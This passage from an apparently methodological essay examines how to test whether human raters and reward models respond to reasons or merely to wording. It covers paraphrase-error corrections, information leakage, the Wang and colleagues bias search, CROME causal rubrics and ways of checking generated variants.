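If the tester knows c and v, solving the equations recovers the true rates:

> f = [(1 − v)F − cS] / (1 − c − v)
>
> s = [(1 − c)S − vF] / (1 − c − v)

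With the numbers above, f = (0.076 − 0.041) / 0.70 = 0.05 and s = (0.369 − 0.019) / 0.70 = 0.50. As c + v approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and small errors in the observed rates produce large errors in f and s. When c + v is exactly 1, the two observed rates are equal for any rater, so no correction is possible.

The correction can change a conclusion. The hypothetical model judge in the earlier example changed its choice for 8% of responses when the test was repeated, 14% after a paraphrase and 41% after a reason-altering edit. The next table shows what happens if 20% of the reason-altering edits failed and some of the paraphrases changed content.

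| Share of paraphrases that change content | Corrected rate for paraphrases | Framing sensitivity after subtracting the 8% for repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0% | 6.0 points |
| 5% | 12.2% | 4.2 points |
| 10% | 10.1% | 2.1 points |
| 15% | 7.8% | −0.2 points |

Any conclusion about whether this judge reacts to wording at all depends on c, which the tester can only estimate. Finding 10 faulty paraphrases in a random sample of 100 would give a 95% interval for c of roughly 5% to 17%, which covers the last three rows. Checking the variants and discarding the faulty ones before rating begins is therefore better than correcting for them afterwards, provided the checks are good.

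The formulas also depend on assumptions that may be wrong. An accidental change is often smaller than a deliberate one, so a faulty paraphrase probably changes approval less often than the £90 edit does. If accidental changes affected approval 20% of the time instead of 50%, an observed rate of 0.095 would mean f was about 0.083. The formula would still give 0.05, understating the rater's sensitivity to wording.

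Incoherent edits break the other assumption, that failed edits act like faithful paraphrases. If the 20% of edits that failed were all incoherent and changed approval 80% of the time, the observed rate for reason-altering edits would be 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.56. This is already above the true rate of 0.50, and the correction would move the estimate further from it. A tester should count incoherent edits separately from those that change nothing relevant.

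Finally, the faults must be unrelated to how easily each response's approval changes. Long, heavily qualified responses may have more silent content changes, and their approval may also be the easiest to change. Estimating the rates separately for short and long responses would partly address this.

### Faithful wording that still conveys something new

Even a paraphrase that preserves every stated fact can give the rater new information. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this *information leakage*. Two logically equivalent wordings can convey different information because people don't choose their words at random. Someone who describes a glass as half empty may be hinting that it used to be full, and a listener who draws that conclusion isn't making a logical mistake.

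"Definitely replace the boiler" likewise suggests that the adviser knows more than the response states. If confident advice is right more often than hesitant advice, a rater has a good reason to prefer it. High framing sensitivity would then partly reflect sensible inferences, not only a preference for confident style.

Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, presents evidence that tone can carry real information. In an earnings call, executives present their company's results to investors and financial analysts. Matera trained statistical models to predict analysts' forecasts and the earnings companies later reported from the text of these calls. Matera then used a language model to rewrite the executives' remarks, for example to sound more uncertain or more optimistic, while keeping the figures the same.

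More uncertain language lowered predicted earnings, measured relative to the share price, by about 41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but lowered predicted analyst forecasts by only about 9. Matera concludes that analysts react too little to uncertainty and too much to optimism. Analysts should therefore take tone into account, but weight it differently than they do now.

The rewritten remarks were given only to the statistical models, so the results are predictions, not the reactions of actual analysts. Such rewrites also create a problem for any test of approval. An executive's uncertain tone is informative because the executive chose it, perhaps knowing that trouble was coming. In a generated variant, the tester's instruction determines the tone, so the tone is not evidence about the facts. A rater who applies a rule that works well on ordinary responses may therefore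 look biased in the test.

Reason-altering edits have a similar problem. Survey experiments need what the political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey call *information equivalence*, which means that the versions of a scenario should differ only in what they lead people to believe about the feature under study. For example, people who read that a country is a democracy may also assume that it is rich. Someone who reads that a boiler repair costs £90 may likewise assume that the fault is minor and that the boiler will last for years, even though they also read that it is likely to fail. Approval may then fall because of the assumed reliability rather than the price.

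Testers can reduce these inferences by stating more of the facts in every version. If both the plain and the confident advice put the chance of failure this year at 70%, raters have less to infer from the word "definitely". Testers can also ask human raters afterwards how likely the boiler is to fail. If the answers are the same for both versions and approval still differs, beliefs about failure don't explain the difference, although raters may have inferred something the testers didn't ask about.

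Information leakage justifies a reaction only in proportion to the information leaked. Matera's finding that analysts overreact to optimism is indirect evidence that some framing effects are larger than the wording warrants. A tester could make a similar comparison for a reward model by collecting ordinary responses to questions with known answers and measuring how much more often the confident ones are correct. If they are hardly more accurate but confidence adds several points to the score, sensible inference can't explain the preference.

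## How the generator's idea of relevance shapes the test

A confident tone can be a fair clue to what an adviser knows. In some responses, tone also matters in its own right. An instruction such as "change only what is irrelevant" leaves the generator to decide when it does. If the boiler advice ended with "I know this is a lot of money to find before winter," a generator might cut that sentence as padding, while a householder might value it because it suggests the adviser had thought about their budget. If the householder gives the shorter version a lower score, the test records the difference as a reaction to wording.

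### When tone is a reason

Both replies to each of these hypothetical messages give the same instructions.

| Message | One reply | Another reply | Why the tone may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My father died last week. How do I cancel his phone contract?" | "I'm so sorry about your father. Send the company a copy of the death certificate and it will close the account." | "Send the company a copy of the death certificate and it will close the account." | Sympathy may be part of a good reply to someone who is grieving |
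| "I can smell gas near the boiler." | "Get out of the house, then call the gas emergency line!" | "It would be sensible to leave the house and then call the gas emergency line." | Urgency tells the user how dangerous the situation is |

Few people would defend the relaxed reply about gas, but people could reasonably disagree about the sympathy. Some would find the second reply to the bereaved user cold. Others would rather get the paperwork done, or would find condolences from a machine hollow. Researchers who treat sympathy as style will conclude that the first group is swayed by wording, while those who treat it as a reason will conclude that the second group ignores reasons.

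Published work has the same difficulty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* includes politeness among the features that merely accompany good answers. It also describes a test item in which a user in despair asks a chatbot for emotional support. The benchmark's correct answer is to decline and recommend a professional, but all three reward models tested gave higher scores to an empathetic reply with suggestions for coping. The paper counts this as a failure, although it acknowledges that helpfulness and safety conflict here, and plenty of readers would also prefer the empathetic reply.

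He and colleagues treat precise-sounding uncertainty as a possible bias, but it can also be a good reason for a rater to approve of a response. If good data support a 70% chance that the boiler will fail this winter, that figure may be the most useful part of the response.

### Three ways in

The generator's judgment of relevance can affect which features it proposes for testing, which ones it tries to keep unchanged while editing, and which ones it omits entirely.

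When a model proposes the features, its proposals determine what gets tested. If it suggests only length, lists and flattery, the tester won't learn whether sympathy affects rater approval.

The tester's instructions partly determine what the generator preserves. Wang and colleagues normally told their generators to add one feature and keep everything else the same, including the approximate length, style and tone, but they didn't list the facts. For their experiments on formatting, they added the factual content and the rest of the formatting to the list. When they tested invented details, the facts had to change, so they instead added whether the answer refuses the request. Each list is sensible for its purpose, but the meaning of "everything else" changes with the list.

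The generator also has to favor one instruction over another when they conflict. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the original answer is "I can't help with that", and the feature to add is a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. The rewrite has 18 words instead of 5. A rater could score it higher because of the suggestion, because it is longer, or because it offers anything at all.

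When nobody considers a feature, its effect can be attributed to something else. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, train reward models to judge content instead of length. They define two responses as having the same content if they convey the same meaning, even if the tone, redundancy or structure differs. They also assume that any preference between two responses of about equal length reflects content. Suppose two equally long replies convey the same meaning and a reward model prefers the warmer one. Under this assumption, the preference counts as recognising better content, although the content is the same by definition.

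### A search that proposes its own features

Wang and colleagues looked for features that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B rewards and people dislike, without choosing the features in advance. Asking people about every candidate would have been expensive, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score and the judge picks the version with the feature in less than half of its comparisons.

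Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice, and had language models turn each topic into user prompts. Six open models answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. The researchers then showed a language model several answers to the same prompt, in order of score, and had it suggest features that set the high-scoring ones apart. To draw out undesirable features, they reversed the scores it was shown, so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst. This probably also made the language model less likely to suggest features it considers virtues, such as a reassuring tone, however much the reward model overvalued them.

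Each search began with 64 candidate features. GPT-5-mini added each one to a sample of answers, and the reward model and the judge compared the results with the originals. The program kept the 16 candidates that best combined a high reward with the judge's disapproval, and a language model wrote four variations on each. After several rounds, the search had tested 320 candidates and kept ten. This design found more and stronger biases than one that tested 320 candidates in a single round, but Wang and colleagues ran each design only once.

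Wang and colleagues then tested the remaining candidates on new prompts with three generators (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). They removed duplicates by hand, along with features that people would not find undesirable, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, a candidate passed if the reward model preferred it in variants from at least two generators and the judge disapproved of it in variants from at least two. Ten of the 17 passed.

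Here are six of the candidates. Each cell has one figure per generator, apparently in the order GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Feature added | Average change in reward | Judge's win rate for the version with the feature | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
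| A sentence on "what would change my view" | +3.08, +1.99, +1.71 | 43%, 59%, 33% | No |
| A suggestion to see a mental health professional | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | Yes |
| Long paragraphs in a list of TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |

Adding "Hope this helps!" to a response reliably raises its score by almost a point but adds nothing to the answer. It did not count as a bias because Wang and colleagues' definition requires the judge to disapprove of the change, and the judge was indifferent. In a test of framing sensitivity, it would be one of the clearest results.

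The result for gathering evidence is weaker than its pass suggests. With Claude Haiku's variants the judge didn't disfavor it, and with Grok's the reward model showed no preference. The reward model and the judge disagreed only on GPT-5-mini's variants. The candidate passed because the reward model test and the judge test could rely on different pairs of generators. Another of the ten candidates, describing the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught, shows the same pattern.

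GPT-5-mini also produced the largest increase in reward for 12 of the 17 candidates, and Grok for none. This is to be expected, because only GPT-5-mini writes the variants during the search, so the search keeps features that work particularly well in its wording. The long TikTok paragraphs are the extreme case, with an effect of 6.37 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for Claude Haiku.

### Triple spaces and invented quotations

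The most surprising result began with a spelling mistake in one sampled answer, which led the proposing model to suggest minor spelling errors as a feature. Adding such errors lowered the reward, as did the next variation, repeated words. Extra spacing between words raised the reward, and the search arrived at triple spaces.

The triple-space feature came from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics. Across 20 topics, triple spaces raised the average reward for 13 and lowered it for 7. The effect ranged from +2.37 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory to −3.68 when they wanted help with a workplace email. A tester who had tried only emails would have concluded that triple spaces generally lower the reward.

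Spacing is clearly irrelevant, since hardly anyone would call it a reason, and invented evidence is just as clearly relevant. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with a short quotation from a named official or organisation. One original answer says it can't verify whether an update to the game Elden Ring let players on different machines play together. The rewrite adds that the game's developer, FromSoftware, stated "No crossplay changes."

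Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was a special case of a broader pattern, so they wrote their own description asking for specific but false details. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, and the judge's win rate for the altered answers was about 16%. The proposing model had found a real fault but described it too narrowly. A developer who took the model's description literally might remove fake quotations from the training data but leave fake dates in.

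Several other confirmed biases are more debatable. Suggesting a mental health professional to someone who believes in chemtrails could be condescending or considerate, depending on the person. Another is adding short explanations of technical terms in brackets. In one of the published examples the user had asked for a short answer, so the additions are clearly unwelcome, but a different user might be glad of them. Wang and colleagues print examples so that readers can confirm that the rewrites are worse. They expected the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge was capable and broadly shared human values. That is convincing for triple spaces, but less so for features people disagree about.

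### What the search misses

Wang and colleagues tested what the proposing step overlooks by adding an artificial bonus to the reward of any answer that opened with a word such as "Sure", used section headings or contained a list. The model often proposed the opening word even when random noise was much larger than the bonus.

How common the feature was in the sampled answers mattered more. The model did best when many answers had the feature and many lacked it. It often missed features that were rare or almost universal, because the answers then contained little contrast for it to detect. Each measurement used only ten attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

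If all the sampled answers are polite, the proposing model will never list politeness, even if the reward model's scores depend on little else. Three of the six models that wrote the answers were Llama models, and Skywork-V2-8B is also based on a Llama model, so habits that this family shares may be especially hard to find. The later rounds help somewhat, since they led from a single typo to triple spacing, which none of the original answers contained.

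### What the checks on the pairs establish

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to check the pairs. It detected the requested feature in more than 90% of the rewrites for every candidate except the long TikTok paragraphs, where the figure was 77%. To save money, they used the original answers as the versions without the feature. This was reasonable for most candidates, but when the feature was praise for the user's vigilance, GPT-5-mini detected it in about a third of the originals. In those pairs both versions have the feature, which makes the measured effect too small.

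The three generators' variants of the same answer tended to produce similar changes in reward. The range of changes was almost identical across generators for triple spaces, but for claims that the assistant "continuously learns", two generators' results differed more than chance would easily explain.

GPT-5-mini also rated the pairs from 1 to 10 on how well the change was limited to the intended feature, and most received a 9 or 10. Finally, a language model guessed which feature had changed in pairs of responses, and another model judged most of the guesses essentially right.

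These checks are good evidence that the generators usually followed their instructions, but weaker evidence that nothing else important changed. A model could correctly guess that a rewrite adds advice to seek professional help even if the rewrite is also more than three times as long as the original. To rate a pair, GPT-5-mini also has to decide which other differences should lower the rating, so the rating depends on the same kind of judgement it is meant to check.

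### Training a reward model on a language model's list

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* goes further by using a language model's idea of relevance to train reward models. Its method, CROME, divides the features of an answer into *causal attributes*, which determine quality, and *spurious attributes*, which only accompany it. CROME assumes that the true quality of an answer depends only on the question and the causal attributes. It also assumes that this relationship would stay the same if different people labelled the answers, but that the influence of spurious attributes might change.

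Nobody knows the true causal attributes, so a language model names them. Gemini 2.0 Flash receives a question and two example answers, and lists five important, non-overlapping attributes with weights that add up to 1. When the question asked for a table of two possible causes of global warming, it weighted accuracy at 0.30, completeness at 0.25, clarity at 0.20, format at 0.15 and conciseness at 0.10. The model then lists specific things that would strengthen or weaken each attribute.

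CROME uses the list to build *causal pairs*. Gemini makes the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better, one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to rank the better version in each pair higher. In the less accurate version of the global warming answer, for example, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter".

The attributes overlap in practice. To reduce clarity, Gemini deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. To make the answer less concise, it added an explanation that clearing forests causes warming because sunlight "is reflected back", which contradicts the original's statement that cleared land reflects less sunlight. A model check passed both edits, so the reward model learns to score the wordier version lower partly because of a factual error.

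CROME's *neutral pairs* are meant to teach the reward model to ignore all spurious features without anyone having to list them. The program takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In one example, two answers about a seventeenth-century play are paired with a question about computer cables. Neither answer addresses that question, so their differences in length or layout shouldn't matter.

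If Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, training minimises:

> Loss when the first answer is labelled better = −log σ(Δ)
>
> Loss for a tie = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

The loss for a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal. A gap of 2 points gives a loss of 0.13 if the higher-scoring answer is labelled better, 1.13 if the pair is labelled a tie, and 2.13 if the lower-scoring answer is labelled better. Because the labels depend on what the generator treats as an improvement, the generator determines which gaps the reward model learns to widen and which to close.

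### What CROME gains and what it passes on

The paper compares CROME with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. All three start from the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT and about 60,000 UltraFeedback preferences. RewardBench contains answer pairs with a known winner, and reWordBench alters those pairs in ways meant to preserve their meaning. These results are for reward models that compare two answers directly.

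| Test | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average accuracy | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety questions | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| reWordBench, average accuracy | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback preferences | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

The gains are large, especially where the correct answer is short. They are smaller for reward models that score one answer at a time. Among these, CROME's average on RewardBench was 2 points higher than RRM's, but its accuracy on difficult chat questions was about 3 points lower. Agreement with preferences like those in the original training data did not improve. The added pairs seem to have changed which qualities the reward model scores highly, in a way that improves its results on these benchmarks.

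The reward model trained on Gemini's pairs scored 87.9% on RewardBench, while Gemini scored 85.0% when it judged the answers directly. The CROME paper uses this result to answer the possible objection that CROME simply copies Gemini's judgements, and the result does show that the reward model learned more than Gemini's verdicts. But the reward model may still depend on Gemini's list of attributes, because a student model can become more accurate than its teacher while considering only the attributes in the teacher's list.

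Another experiment suggests that the list matters a great deal. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers built the causal pairs from five attributes they describe as commonly spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. But whether such features are relevant depends on the question. Gemini had named format as a causal attribute for the global warming table, reasonably, since the user had asked for a table, and fluency for a translation into Polish.

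Gemini's choice of relevant attributes affects what the reward model learns to prefer. If sympathy is not among the five attributes Gemini lists for the bereaved user's question, no causal pair will train the reward model to favour it. If sympathy is listed, the reward model will learn to prefer the sympathetic reply, even though some people want only instructions. The program also discards most pairs that a reward model trained on the original preferences already ranks confidently as labelled. The pairs it keeps include some where that model disagrees with the new label, and training then follows the new label.

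The neutral pairs depend less on the generator's view of relevance, but they may not work as intended. A reward model could satisfy them by scoring two answers as tied when neither addresses the question, and still prefer bullet points when both answers are relevant. According to the paper, the pairs teach the model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers.

The researchers also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, where both respond to the relevant question. Adding these ties improved on RRM by 3.3 points on RewardBench, compared with 5.4 for the unrelated questions, but by 9.9 points on reWordBench, compared with 8.1. But paraphrases bring back the original problem. If the generator drops the condolence from a reply and the label is a tie, the reward model learns that condolences don't matter.

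### When the generator, checker and rater are related

A checker can catch some of the generator's mistakes if the two miss different details. Suppose each misses 20% of the relevant details in a set of responses. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 4% of the details will be missed by both. If they miss the same details, that figure rises to 20%, and the checker catches none of the generator's mistakes.

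A different problem arises when the rater is related to the generator. The generator edits the features it treats as important, and a rater with the same priorities responds as predicted, so its reason sensitivity looks high. If both ignore sympathy, for example, no edit will test for it, and the test will miss this flaw in the rater. The same rater could score much lower on a test designed by people.

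When a model judge stands in for human disapproval, it can completely miss a bias it shares with the reward model. If both score an empty phrase highly, the phrase looks like a merit. Wang and colleagues' definition can therefore identify only those reward model faults that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't share.

Some of these relationships exist in the study. GPT-5-mini wrote all the variants for the search and a third of those for the final test, and it also checked the variants' quality. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes from the same company as one of the generators, Claude Haiku 4.5. If the published figures follow the order in which the paper names the generators, the judge was most lenient towards Claude Haiku's variants for 11 of the 17 candidates, compared with about a third expected without favouritism. The judge didn't know which model had written each variant, so Claude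 Haiku may have made milder edits, but a shared sense of what makes a good answer could produce the same pattern.

Using a reward model as the rater doesn't guarantee that the rater is independent of the generator. Developers usually build reward models from language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten leading open reward models differ significantly along several dimensions of human value. The title attributes these differences to pretraining. A reward model and a generator with the same base model may therefore share priorities that neither acquired from human ratings. To separate the influence of the base model from later training, a tester could use the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues studied, which share a training method but have different base models.

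Models from different companies may not be independent either, because they learn from much of the same public text and sometimes from one another's output. A tester can check whether they make the same mistakes by giving each model the same deliberately flawed variants and counting how often they miss the same flaw.

### Remedies

Human raters can say what they consider relevant before they see any variants. For the phone contract question, each rater would read the user's message and note whether a good reply should express sympathy. The tester can then judge each rater by that rater's own standard. Marking down the reply without sympathy is consistent for a rater who asked for it, but it shows that a rater who called tone irrelevant is still influenced by wording.

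People won't list all their reasons, because some occur to them only when they read a response and others seem too obvious to mention. A reward model can't supply a list, so the tester would have to ask people like those whose judgements the model predicts. Wang and colleagues did not ask raters for reasons in advance, and CROME gets its list from a language model, so this remedy remains a proposal for tests of this kind.

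A written standard of relevance is easier to apply. Its main benefit is that readers can see what it allows and object, as they can with Kim and colleagues' definition of "same content", which allows tone to vary. A standard can also include conditions. In CROME, GPT-4 compared answers under instructions to give less weight to style, formatting, length and politeness unless these affected the clarity or usefulness of what the user had asked for. That is better than a fixed list, although the judge still has to decide when the exception applies. Several studies have used written standards, but using one doesn't test it. A direct test would be to produce variants under two standards and see whether the conclusions about the rater change.

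Researchers have tested the use of several generators more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues' results show why using more than one is valuable, since the effect of long TikTok paragraphs largely disappeared with two of the three generators. For CROME, the researchers compared the attributes that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B-IT named for 50 questions. Two other models judged that about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes matched on average, so between a quarter and a third differed. When Gemma replaced Gemini throughout, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still above RRM's. But both models come from Google, so their agreement may reflect a shared bias, and a generator from another company would have been a harder test.

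Pathmanathan and Huang use a reward model's scores to guide their search. The search doesn't need a list of features, so it can find failures that nobody would have proposed. Someone still has to decide whether the feature behind each failure was relevant.

When people disagree about whether a feature is relevant, the tester can report the results for that feature separately. Suppose a test has 200 framing edits. In 150 of them, the generator changes only word order or synonyms, and approval changes in 6 more cases than when raters see identical text again. In the other 50, it removes an expression of sympathy, and approval changes in 20 more cases than with identical text. The overall framing sensitivity is 26 out of 200, or 13 percentage points. Reported separately, it is 4 points for rewording and 40 points for removing sympathy.

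The separate figures let readers apply their own view of whether sympathy matters, and the tester can look more closely at the 40. Raters who always prefer the sympathetic reply and raters who always prefer the plain one are consistently applying different standards, but a rater who switches between the two on similar questions is making unstable judgements under either standard. Wang and colleagues' breakdown of triple spacing by topic shows how much an average can obscure differences between topics, but they removed features that people might not find undesirable instead of reporting them separately. Neither their study nor the CROME paper tests whether separate reporting would change the conclusions about a rater.

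## Checking variants before they are rated

Generators make mistakes at a rate nobody knows in advance, so each variant must be checked before a rater sees it. The checker may be a person, a model or a simple rule. It must confirm first that the requested change was made, then that the other reasons are still there, and finally that the text is still fluent and coherent.

### Did the requested change happen?

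If the change involves a figure, a name or a particular word, a short program is enough to check it. For example, the program can confirm that the boiler advice now contains £90 and search for any remaining £900.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) relied on a program of this kind even though two model judges were available. The paper tests probes, which read a concept such as sentiment from a language model's internal activity, by editing reviews and measuring how the probes' readings change. Some edits added or removed a negation, for example by turning "doesn't work" into "fails". Klein checked these edits against a list of negation words because the judges had missed real changes in a pilot. The generator only proposed replacement phrases, and a program inserted them, so the rest of the review could not change.

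Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also prefer to detect features with code. They look for shortcuts that text classifiers use, and write each suspected shortcut as an expression that is either true or false of a text. When they asked language models to detect ten simple features, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code 93.9% of the time, but this fell to 84.8% for features that combined several conditions. A smaller Gemini model agreed with the code 58.2% of the time on the combined features.

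A paraphrase is meant to change the wording. The tester can measure that change by word overlap or by *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length. Tran reports edit distance alongside a model judge's verdicts, because a verdict that two texts mean the same is weak evidence if they are almost identical. The median distance ranged from 0.13 for character-level edits to 0.52 for rewrites by a model.

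A word list can't confirm that a response sounds more confident. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to score how noticeable each framing edit was, from 1 to 5. The pass mark was 2, which the scale describes as a minimal trace. The average was above 4.2, so most edits were much stronger than that, but a test made up of edits that scored 2 would make any rater look unaffected by framing.

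### Did the other reasons survive?

This is the hardest check, and every tool for it tends to miss a particular kind of fault. Each hypothetical paraphrase below contains a fault that one of these tools could easily miss.

| Tool | Original | Faulty paraphrase | Why it could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "The boiler is not safe to use." | "The boiler is safe to use." | Nearly all the words match |
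| Embedding similarity | "The boiler is likely to fail." | "The boiler is unlikely to fail." | The topic is the same |
| Entailment in both directions | "You could always wait for it to break." | "Waiting until it breaks is always an option." | The literal meaning survives, but the implied warning is weaker |
| Comparison of extracted claims | "It is worth replacing because the repair costs £900." | "It is worth replacing, but the repair costs £900." | Both contain the same two claims |
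| Model judge | "The repair takes two days." | "The repair takes three days." | The judge may treat the change as minor |
| Human reader | "The total comes to £1,246." | "The total comes to £1,264." | The figures look alike |

Two texts can have almost the same embedding, with a similarity near 1, even when one negates the other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about research grants, which differed in whether funding "may be available" or "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), such results occur because similarity scores mainly reflect topic. A high similarity threshold therefore removes off-topic paraphrases but not those that reverse the meaning.

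An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, and the tester has to run it in both directions. Testing whether the paraphrase follows from the original exposes claims that the generator has added. The reverse test should catch omissions, such as when "Replace it, unless it is under warranty" is paraphrased as "Replace it", because the original does not follow from the paraphrase. In *D-Judge* (2026), this two-way check matched human labels on 100 rewritten responses better than embedding similarity did, and people agreed with 90% of its acceptances.

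Entailment models are weaker at judging what a text implies than what it states, as Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) found when they built a dataset of implied cases for *Entailed Between the Lines*. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that models also often treat an accusation as a fact, or assume that something a person anticipated happened. They could make the same mistake with advice that quotes an installer's warning.

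Comparing extracted claims gives a more useful record because it shows which reason changed. A language model breaks each version into short statements, and the checker looks for a match for each. *AtomEval* (2026) uses this method on rewritten factual claims and flags any rewrite that deletes, weakens or generalises a quantity, a negation or an expression of certainty. The method also suits reason-altering edits, where exactly one statement should differ.

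Extraction can introduce errors. If the model drops "might" when it extracts claims, a tentative claim will match a certain one. *TriQua* (2026) guards against this with a prompt that tells a model to compare each extracted claim with its source and fail any that has lost an "if", an "unless" or a "probably". *CREDENCE* (2026) looks for 27 reporting verbs such as "claimed" and "warned", but it recognises only the forms on its list, so it can miss a verb whose tense has changed.

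Extraction can also remove the reasoning, which is a worse problem for a test of reasons. The instructions in *CREDENCE* split both "A because B" and "A but B" into A and B, so the link between them is lost. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires each claim to mean the same alone as it does in context, which helps with pronouns and missing conditions. A tester who counts inferences as reasons should have the model list "the cost is a reason to replace the boiler" as a separate claim.

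Model judges can consider all of this at once, but they also accept changes that matter. Hwang and colleagues accepted framing edits that scored 3 out of 5 for preserving facts, which allows one or two added or missing details. One published example got full marks even though a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization" became "certain and absolute", and the sacrifice that would prevent it became "the one action" that could. The second change rules out any alternative, which adds a new reason to choose the sacrifice. When three human annotators scored a sample of the edits, they agreed with the judge least on preserving facts, with a rank correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.81 on naturalness.

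### Is the text still fluent and coherent?

Raters can disapprove of a variant just because it reads awkwardly. Judges often call unedited informal writing disfluent, so Klein rejected an edit only if a judge rated the source as fluent and the edited text as disfluent. This rule misses unrequested improvements, such as corrected spelling, and further damage to a source already rated disfluent.

The check can also be far too strict. Klein's edits included harmless synonym swaps, and Qwen3-32B flagged a loss of fluency in 42% of the swaps in biographies and 51% of those in restaurant reviews. The other judge, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 3% and 8%.

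Coherence needs a separate check because a grammatical response can still contradict itself. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tests measures of factual accuracy by damaging correct answers. Some of its edits left the meaning unchanged and others made the answer inconsistent, and the paper recommends rejecting the inconsistent ones. An entailment model can compare the sentences within a response and flag a repair that is priced at £90 in one sentence and £900 in another. It is less likely to notice that advice to replace a boiler no longer makes sense after an edit changes the price, so a model judge or a person is better suited to that check.

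### How well two model judges did on restaurant reviews

Klein also measured how often the judges' verdicts were right. Crowd workers had edited the restaurant reviews to change the sentiment about one aspect, either the food or the service. Five other workers had labelled each version as positive, negative or silent about the food, and likewise about the service. An edit counted as a failure if the majority label for the aspect it was supposed to change stayed the same.

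The two judges saw the versions in random order and did not know which was edited or what should have changed. Klein accepted a pair only if both judges found that the intended aspect had changed and the other had not, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency.

| | Pairs | Share accepted | Pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed edits | 89 | 16% | 14 |
| Sound edits | 440 | 50% | 220 |
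| All | 529 | 44% | 234 |

Of the 234 accepted pairs, 220 (94%) were correct, compared with 83% of the original 529. The check also rejected half of the correct pairs, although some of these may have had faults that the workers' labels didn't cover.

The 94% also depends on how many edits fail, and Klein deliberately included every known failure. If the judges' acceptance rates for failed edits and for sound edits each stayed the same but only 5% of edits had failed, about 98% of the accepted pairs would be correct. If 40% had failed, 82% would be correct.

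These labels record only the sentiment about food and service, so they are of little use for detecting silent content changes. To test for those, Klein took product reviews and biographies whose edits both judges had accepted, planted one known error in each, and had them judged again. Each dataset had 50 examples of each type of error.

| Planted error | Share that both judges still accepted |
|---|---|
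| None | 86% to 94% |
| Occupation changed | 0% |
| Opinion reversed | 6% to 8% |
| Words garbled | 0% to 10% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 16% to 18% |
| Minor fact changed | 52% to 88% |

The judges caught gross errors but missed small ones. Klein's rule allows minor changes in meaning, and some of the planted facts were trivial, but a seemingly minor fact could matter, such as the length of the guarantee in advice about boilers. Changes in strength are a particular concern for framing edits. gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of these changes, so the second judge provided nearly all the protection against them.

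The judges often disagreed about which edits to accept. Klein reports Cohen's kappa values from 0.06 to 0.55, where 0 means two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. The lowest value was for synonym swaps in biographies, the edits in the study closest to paraphrases. One judge accepted 97% of them and the other 60%. Kappa tends to be low when one judge accepts almost everything, but the 37-point gap is still serious because the choice of judge would decide whether more than a third of these variants entered the test.

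Human readers are also an imperfect standard. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other four on 90% to 91% of the restaurant pairs, and gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority on 92%.

### Keeping the label and keeping every reason

Ravuru and Srivastava had one graduate-level reviewer audit 100 edits that their model checker had accepted. Each edit was supposed to remove a shortcut and preserve the correct label. Half were to pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reviewer found that the label was preserved in 45 of these 50 edits, and in 49 of the 50 edits to online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. The overall rate was 94%, with a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 97%.

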